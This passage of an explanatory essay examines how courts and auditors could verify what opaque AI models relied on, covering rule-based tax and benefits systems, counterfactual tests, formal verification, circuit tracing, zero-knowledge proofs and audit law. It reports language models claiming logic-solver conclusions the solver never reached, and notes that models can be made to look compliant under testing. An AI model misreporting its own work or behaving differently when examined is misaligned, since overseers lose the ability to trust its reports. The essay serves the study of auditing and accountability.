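Jurayj and colleagues tested the approach on 100 invented American tax cases. When GPT-5 calculated the tax directly, it got 76 right and 24 wrong. When it only translated the facts, and a program with hand-written tax rules calculated the tax, 86 answers were right, nine were wrong and five cases got no answer. When GPT-5 had to write the rules as well, only 53 answers were right, 13 were wrong and 34 cases got no answer.

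An office can also send doubtful cases to a person. With GPT-4.1, Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer only if the direct calculation and the rule-based one agreed. This produced 47 correct answers and no wrong ones, and left 53 cases for a human expert.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, suspected that models did well on these cases partly because they had seen them in training. They changed the incomes and the tax rules and tested again. For GPT-5, the percentages of correct answers were:

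| Type of question | Direct answer | Extracted facts and fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tax owed, original cases | 80 | 83 |
| Tax owed, changed incomes and rules | 74 | 89 |
| Yes-or-no questions without arithmetic | 90 | 81 |

Fixed rules helped most when the model could not rely on memory. This was less clear for some other models, and o4-mini lost about 15 points with either method. Direct answers were better on questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, where translating the situation into logic is harder than judging it.

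Newer work reduces the need to write every rule by hand. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) had a language model turn tax forms and their instructions into programs, compared each cell with returns that people had prepared, and repaired the parts that disagreed. The programs were correct in every cell of 51 returns held back for testing, while the best language model working alone reached 66%. Tax forms suit this method unusually well because each cell has a single right answer to check against.

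Fixed rules also stay the same from month to month. Simpson and colleagues tested language models on rules with exceptions to exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 cases wrong, and it failed those seven every time in 70 further attempts. By April it got most of them right under the same model name, with no announced change. An office that had tested the March version would not have known that it was now using something different. The researchers work for a company that is piloting a rule-based system for immigration cases, so they have an interest in the comparison. They acknowledge that their design moves uncertainty into the writing of the rules rather than removing it.

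All of this holds only if the program is actually run. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate contract clauses into logic and then report what a logic solver would conclude. Depending on the model, 15.3% to 52.5% of the answers presented a conclusion that the solver did not reach when the researchers ran it. So a letter that describes a decision as the result of applying the rules is no evidence that anyone applied them.

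Wang and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck. In one case, a clause required a party to return materials on request, and the model added assumptions about permissions and continuing obligations that were not in the text. A reviewer can spot an invented obligation if the system has to quote its source. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool that instructs its language model to quote documents word for word and name the file, and treats a separate logic engine as the authority on which conclusions follow.

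Missing facts are harder to spot than wrong ones. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), a fairly weak language model wrote short programs to extract values from notes, so that people could read the extraction step too. The programs were right about 96.1% of the values they returned, but they found only 91.4% of the values they should have. An officer who checks every row of Ruth's table will catch a wrong wage. But if the model missed a letter showing that one of her children is disabled and put "No" in the second row, the officer would have to search the whole file to find the mistake.

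A logic program can also check the letter an office sends. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, encoded California's SNAP rules and applied them to explanations from 50 appeal cases. If a letter refused Ruth because her income of $2,800 was too high, the program would report a contradiction and identify the rule involved. This tests whether the stated reason could justify the refusal, but it does not establish whether the decision was right or whether the stated reason was the real one.

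### Rules that nobody can write down

SNAP's income tests are easy to program because they consist of numbers. Other laws use terms whose meaning courts work out case by case. Under Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, an insolvency practitioner can cancel a transaction that harmed a bankrupt company's creditors. Among other things, the company must have acted voluntarily, and must have known or been in a position to know that the transaction would harm creditors.

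In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) wrote the structure of the legal article as a program, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. They left "voluntary" and "knew" undefined in code and had language models answer those questions with yes or no, in some runs after reading similar judgments. The program then combined the answers. Depending on the model, six or seven of ten verdicts agreed with the court. The models handled voluntariness fairly well and knowledge badly, and reading similar judgments made no clear difference to the scores. The cases were mostly hard ones from a law journal, so results might be better on routine ones.

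In one case, the fixed rules corrected one model error but not another. A model placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, which would have allowed a presumption that the company knew. The program compared the dates and rejected the presumption. But all three models also classified the company's knowledge as unproven, whereas the court had treated it as established because nobody had properly disputed it. The program had no way to correct that answer and reached the wrong verdict. In another case, two models cited the same earlier judgment for opposite conclusions about whether creditors had suffered.

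Reasonable suspicion is similarly open-ended. A program can record that McFadden saw two men make a dozen trips past a shop window, but no statute specifies how many trips are suspicious. If a rule set the threshold at ten, robbers could evade it by stopping at nine.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in Daniel's case, where the office accepts two payslips if they "make the person's income clear". A system that extracts facts would need a row for whether his income is clear, and a language model would fill it in with yes or no. His name could influence that answer just as it influenced the original recommendation. The office could replace the phrase with something a program can test, such as whether both payslips come from the same employer and differ by less than 10%. His name could then no longer affect the result, but the office would have to refuse a waiter whose two payslips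 differ by 15% because of tips, even if any official could see what he earns.

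## Whether an outsider can verify what an opaque model relied on

An office that wants to pay the waiter may have to let an opaque model judge his income. If the office says the model relies only on permitted facts, an appeals body needs a way to check that claim even though it can't read the model.

A formula makes the claim exact. Let p stand for the permitted facts in a file, q for everything else in it, such as the applicant's name, and f for the model:

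f(p, q) = f(p, q′) for every p, q and q′

The claim that a model relies only on permitted facts means that any two files with the same permitted facts get the same output, however else they differ. (If the model's answers vary between runs, the chance of each answer must be the same for both files.) One pair of files that breaks this rule disproves the claim, but proving it requires knowing something about every possible pair. The claim can also be true but worthless if the permitted facts include a proxy, such as a driver's home district.

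A narrower claim about a single decision would be enough for Daniel Clarke's appeal. The claim is that, with p fixed at the facts in his file, nothing else in the file could have changed his result.

### Running the model on changed files

A counterfactual test changes one input and runs the model again to find a pair that breaks the rule. The tester who changed "Daniel" to "Danielle" did this. If the recommendation changes reliably, the claim is false, and an outsider can see this without understanding the model.

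A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 drivers at random and changes the place of birth in each file, and the route model's flag never changes. If the true rate of violations were r, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In a country that screens a million drivers a year, that still allows up to about 1,000 violations a year. Ten times as many tests with no change would lower the limit to about 0.01%, but no number of random tests would lower it to zero.

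The limit also applies only to drivers like those in the sample. Suppose the model uses place of birth only when it scores people from one village, who make up one in 10,000 drivers. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 random tests would include nobody from the village and so miss the problem. An auditor who suspected the village could find it with a few tests.

An outsider can rarely test every possible input. A model with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10^30 possible combinations, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. A language model that reads letters has far more possible inputs.

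Counterfactual tests can also check an explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits it into claims. The system then tests each doubtful claim against that model, with up to three runs or searches on edited inputs. For example, one claim might be that a game-playing model made a pickaxe to get iron. The system can remove the iron and check whether the model still makes the pickaxe. It deletes or rewrites claims that fail. If the tests cannot settle a claim, the system leaves it out or marks it as uncertain.

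Kim and colleagues tried this on three models trained to play a survival game, in 41 scenarios. An evaluator, also a language model, used each explanation to predict what the game-playing model would do in altered situations, and the researchers checked the predictions by running that model. The predictions were right 46% of the time with tested explanations and 17% of the time with untested ones. When the language model writing the explanations only reread and revised its draft, the predictions were right 18% of the time. The improvement therefore came from running the game-playing model, which required about two and a half times as much text processing.

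More than half of the predictions were still wrong. The evaluator chose what to predict from each explanation, so the 46% is not the share of statements in the explanations that were true.

A second experiment, using models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, shows why it is risky to judge explanations by how sensible they sound. A language model that never ran the models it was explaining scored 0.74, slightly better than the full system's 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5. It could apparently rely on general knowledge of what predicts these outcomes. When the researchers retrained the reoffending model without the number of prior crimes, the language model's score for explaining it fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

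Changing one input at a time can also miss an influence, as it did when the driver's trip and the detective's note were each enough to trigger a flag. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that two inputs may each be irrelevant alone but critical together. They address it by proving results about groups of inputs.

### Proving that certain inputs were enough

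A set of inputs is sufficient for a decision if fixing those inputs guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if leaving out any one of them breaks the guarantee. A proof that Daniel's permitted facts are sufficient for his result would establish the narrower claim without sampling or a margin of error.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a simple way to find a minimal set. A program starts with all the inputs and tries dropping them one at a time. Each time, a second program, called a verifier, checks whether changing the dropped inputs could change the decision. If the verifier proves that it couldn't, the input stays out. Otherwise the input goes back in.

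For the driver, the program might try to drop the trip first. With the note fixed, the score is at least 0.73 with or without the trip, so the flag stays and the program drops the trip. It keeps the note, because dropping both would allow a file with neither, which scores only 0.02. The program then reports that the note was sufficient. If it had tried to drop the note first, it would have reported that the trip was sufficient.

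*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) notes that a decision may have several minimal sufficient sets, which are sets of inputs that each guarantee the decision and include nothing unnecessary. The police can therefore truthfully say that the note guaranteed the flag, even though the trip alone would also have produced it, as the driver says. If a court wants the note to have limited whom the police could stop, it should also ask whether inputs outside the permitted list would have been enough by themselves.

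The main obstacle is computing time. In the networks that researchers usually verify, each artificial neuron either passes a value on or outputs zero, so the number of on-and-off combinations doubles with every neuron. Verification programs avoid checking most combinations by calculating limits on the output and dividing the problem into smaller ones when the limits are too loose. In the worst case, computing time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

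*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports some of the largest results so far. The biggest network had about 17 million parameters and 230,000 neurons of this kind. Finding a sufficient set of pixels took about four hours for a handwritten digit and seven hours for a small colour photograph, averaged over three images of each.

For the digits, the set contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and the verifier had not shown that any of them was needed. The verifier had a minute for each question, and the program kept any pixel it couldn't decide in that time. A looser version of the method lists those undecided pixels separately. It took one to two hours per image and found about 200 pixels in each digit where a change could alter the answer.

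These proofs cover only limited changes to the other pixels, up to a quarter of the full brightness range for the digits and about 6% for the photographs. That limit is reasonable for images, where the usual concern is slight interference. Such proofs would not help Daniel, because replacing his name with another applicant's is not a slight change. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses the definition he would need, in which every other input can take any value in its range.

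To save computation, Boumazouza and colleagues use limits that are looser than the true ones. The resulting sets of inputs are still provably sufficient but may include some that were not needed. The team produced the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a common image-recognition design, on small colour photographs.

A developer can also choose a model that is easier to verify. In a neural additive model, each input passes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that this structure greatly reduces the number of questions the verifier must answer, but also reports that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has over 400 times as many parameters as the largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested.

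### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has a model's parameters can examine its activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. In activation patching, the auditor runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

Suppose the benefits model's log-odds of approval are −1 for Daniel and +1 for Danielle. The auditor copies the activations of one component from Danielle's run into Daniel's, and his log-odds rise to 0.2. The component's score is the share of the gap that the copy closes:

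(patched − Daniel) ÷ (Danielle − Daniel) = (0.2 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.6

So 60% of the name's effect can pass through that component. This is direct evidence about the basis condition, drawn from the model's computation rather than from a written reason.

A low score is weaker evidence, because the effect may be spread across many components, as van Dort and Heuss found for citations in Llama. Disrupting one component removed more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. They think several conditions must hold at once before the model cites. They also note that patching identifies which components matter, but not the paths between them.

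Attribution graphs are an attempt to map those routes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them in four steps:

1. They train a replacement for many of the model's neurons. It consists of "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They run it on one prompt and add corrections so that its output exactly matches the original model's.
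3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and discard the weak links.
4. They label the remaining features and test the graph by changing those features in the original model.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The model had used both the intermediate step and a shortcut, so even a well-tested path may not be the only basis for an answer.

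That example was one of the successes. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they found no problem using their methods, this would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

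Barez and colleagues explain that two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so a mechanism that is absent from the replacement model may be present in the original. An auditor who finds no feature for sex in a graph of Daniel's refusal therefore has not ruled out that his sex affected the decision.

The tools have improved since then. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders draw such graphs for models with public parameters, and later work extended the graphs to attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced computation through a model's own neurons, which avoids some of the doubt about replacements. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the labelling that people had done by hand.

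Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the original's information.

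Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version had sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the auditors to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The method can also reveal that a model has inferred a user's sex or occupation.

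Such a description could give an auditor a good lead in Daniel's case, but it would not settle his appeal, because a model can represent an applicant's sex without using it in the decision. Some descriptions are also false. For instance, they may name a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check important findings by other means, such as changing the prompt or inspecting the training data.

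This research is particularly weak at explaining mistaken decisions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits, the parts of a model that researchers had identified as responsible for a task. Most circuits accounted for the model's correct answers but did not adequately account for its errors. People who appeal a decision usually believe it was wrong, so they need an explanation in the cases where the circuits did worst.

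### Proving which model ran

An auditor's findings apply only to the version of the model they examined. The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on legal rules showed that a model's behaviour can change from one month to the next under the same name. Cryptography can prove that the examined version made a particular decision.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's parameters. Finding different parameters that fit the same string is practically impossible. For each decision, the operator produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model gives this output for this input but reveals nothing else about the parameters. A court or a driver's lawyer can check the proof without seeing the model, so the developer keeps its trade secret.

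The calculations take a lot of computing power, but they are now possible for language models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could generate a proof for a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes.

In the driver's case, a proof could show that the police did not alter her score or run a different model. The proof takes the input as given, so it could not show that the number plate in the record was hers. It also could not show why the model flagged her, since a model that scored drivers by place of birth could have a valid proof for every score.

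Cryptography is more useful when combined with another method. *FairProof* (2024), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, combines a zero-knowledge proof with formal verification, so an outsider can confirm a fairness guarantee for a hidden model. The networks were small because the method still requires formal verification first.

### What auditors are allowed to see

Counterfactual tests require only permission to run the model many times, while formal verification and internal inspection require access to its parameters. Someone has to give the auditor that access. The auditor also needs to be independent of the developer, who can make a model look compliant under testing when it is not.

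The EU's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training and test data of high-risk systems. They can also demand the source code, but only with a reasoned request and only if checking the data and documentation has proved insufficient. A neural network's source code reveals little without the parameters, so an authority would probably need both.

The Act also provides for outside assessment bodies, which can examine a trained model and its parameters as a last resort. But for police risk assessment tools, the developer normally carries out the assessment itself before the tool goes into use. An independent examination would then depend on an authority deciding to look. (These rules do not yet apply to such tools, because of the postponement to December 2027.)

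A person affected by a decision has weaker rights. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may see. The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not cover police investigations.

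American defendants have no general right to examine a model, and courts have differed on whether to allow it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the defendant could check only the answers that went into the score and not their weighting, which the developer kept secret. The court required a written warning about the tool's limits and ruled that judges could not use the score to decide whether someone went to prison.

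In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant's experts must receive the source code of a DNA analysis program, under an order protecting the developer's secrets. Other American courts had refused similar requests. The *Pickett* approach suits the basis condition better because it lets a defence expert look for problems that the developer did not think of or had no reason to report.

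A law can also require an audit without requiring the auditor to check what decisions were based on. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some hiring software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, which an auditor can calculate from past results. These rates may reveal unequal outcomes, but they do not show what the software relied on in any one decision.

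### Does opacity make a model impermissible?

Given these limits, someone might argue that no official should use an opaque model where the law requires facts:

1. Officials may take certain decisions only because of permitted facts, and an independent outsider must be able to confirm that they did.
2. People cannot follow an opaque model's route from input to output by reading it.
3. If people cannot follow that route, no outsider can confirm what the output relied on.
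4. So no outsider can confirm that a decision based on an opaque model's output rests on permitted facts.
5. So officials may not base such decisions on an opaque model.

The second premise is true by definition, but the first is not true of every legal rule. American courts mostly ignore an officer's motives for a traffic stop, and in the drug-dog case, the court accepted test results instead of an explanation of how the dog reached its conclusion. The first premise fits credit law better, because lenders must give their actual reasons for refusing credit.

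The third premise is too strong, because reading a model is only one way to find out what it relied on. For a small network, a verifier can prove that the permitted facts were sufficient. If a large model's only input is a short list of checked facts, nothing else in the file can have affected the output. And 3,000 clean tests justify some confidence, though they are not proof. The premise is much more convincing for a language model that reads a whole file, because the available methods can find forbidden influences but cannot rule them out.

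A defender of opaque models may also reply that the argument applies a double standard, since nobody can read an official's brain either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

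Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's reports about their own reasons often resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that people often infer their reasons from common beliefs about what influences choices. Mayne and colleagues found something similar in their prediction test with language models, where another model's explanation helped almost as much as the model's own.

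The reply has some force, because a premise that disqualified every decision-maker whose reasoning outsiders cannot follow, as the third might, would also disqualify police officers and judges. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) adds that an algorithm can be easier to examine than a person. A tester can run the benefits model on Daniel's file and then on Danielle's, but an official who has already read one file cannot judge the other as if it were new.

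One criticism of the stockings experiment is that it concerned a trivial choice and an influence that nobody had reason to notice. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report accurately on information they are attending to at the time, and that many misleading reports come from asking them later or about things they never attended to. McFadden watched the men outside the shop for at least ten minutes because he suspected a robbery. His account of what made him suspicious deserves more trust than a shopper's account of choosing stockings, though he may still have been influenced by something he was unaware of, such as the men's race.

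Another answer is that an official's reasons do more than describe his past thinking. An officer gives them under oath, a lawyer can question him about them, and he may face consequences if they are false. Alek Schott could use his own dashcam recording to contest the deputy's stated reason. A language model can write equally clear reasons, but it cannot testify and faces no consequences if they are wrong. The people who deploy it could accept responsibility for its reasons, but they would need some evidence that those reasons were true.

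Lawyers also have long experience of what distorts human judgement, so they know to ask about prejudice, tiredness or a grudge. They would hardly think to ask whether a doctor had diagnosed pneumonia from a metal token on the X-ray. And if one model scores every driver in the country, its hidden error affects far more people than one officer's would. (A developer can also correct the error everywhere at once, which is impossible with thousands of officers.)

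The double-standard reply also leaves out how the law already treats human opacity. *Terry* requires specific facts because a judge cannot examine an officer's hunch. The fact that people misreport their reasons supports such requirements, so it is a poor argument for exempting models from them.

Opacity alone does not make a model impermissible, but the people who use it still have something to prove, and how much they should have to prove depends on the decision. A low measured rate of violations might be enough for choosing which files a clerk reads first. For an arrest or a refusal of benefits, it would be reasonable to require evidence about the individual case, including repeated runs on the person's own file. An agency that will not let outsiders run its model has little basis for objecting that models are held to a higher standard than officers, because the main advantage of a model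 over an officer is that outsiders can test it this way.
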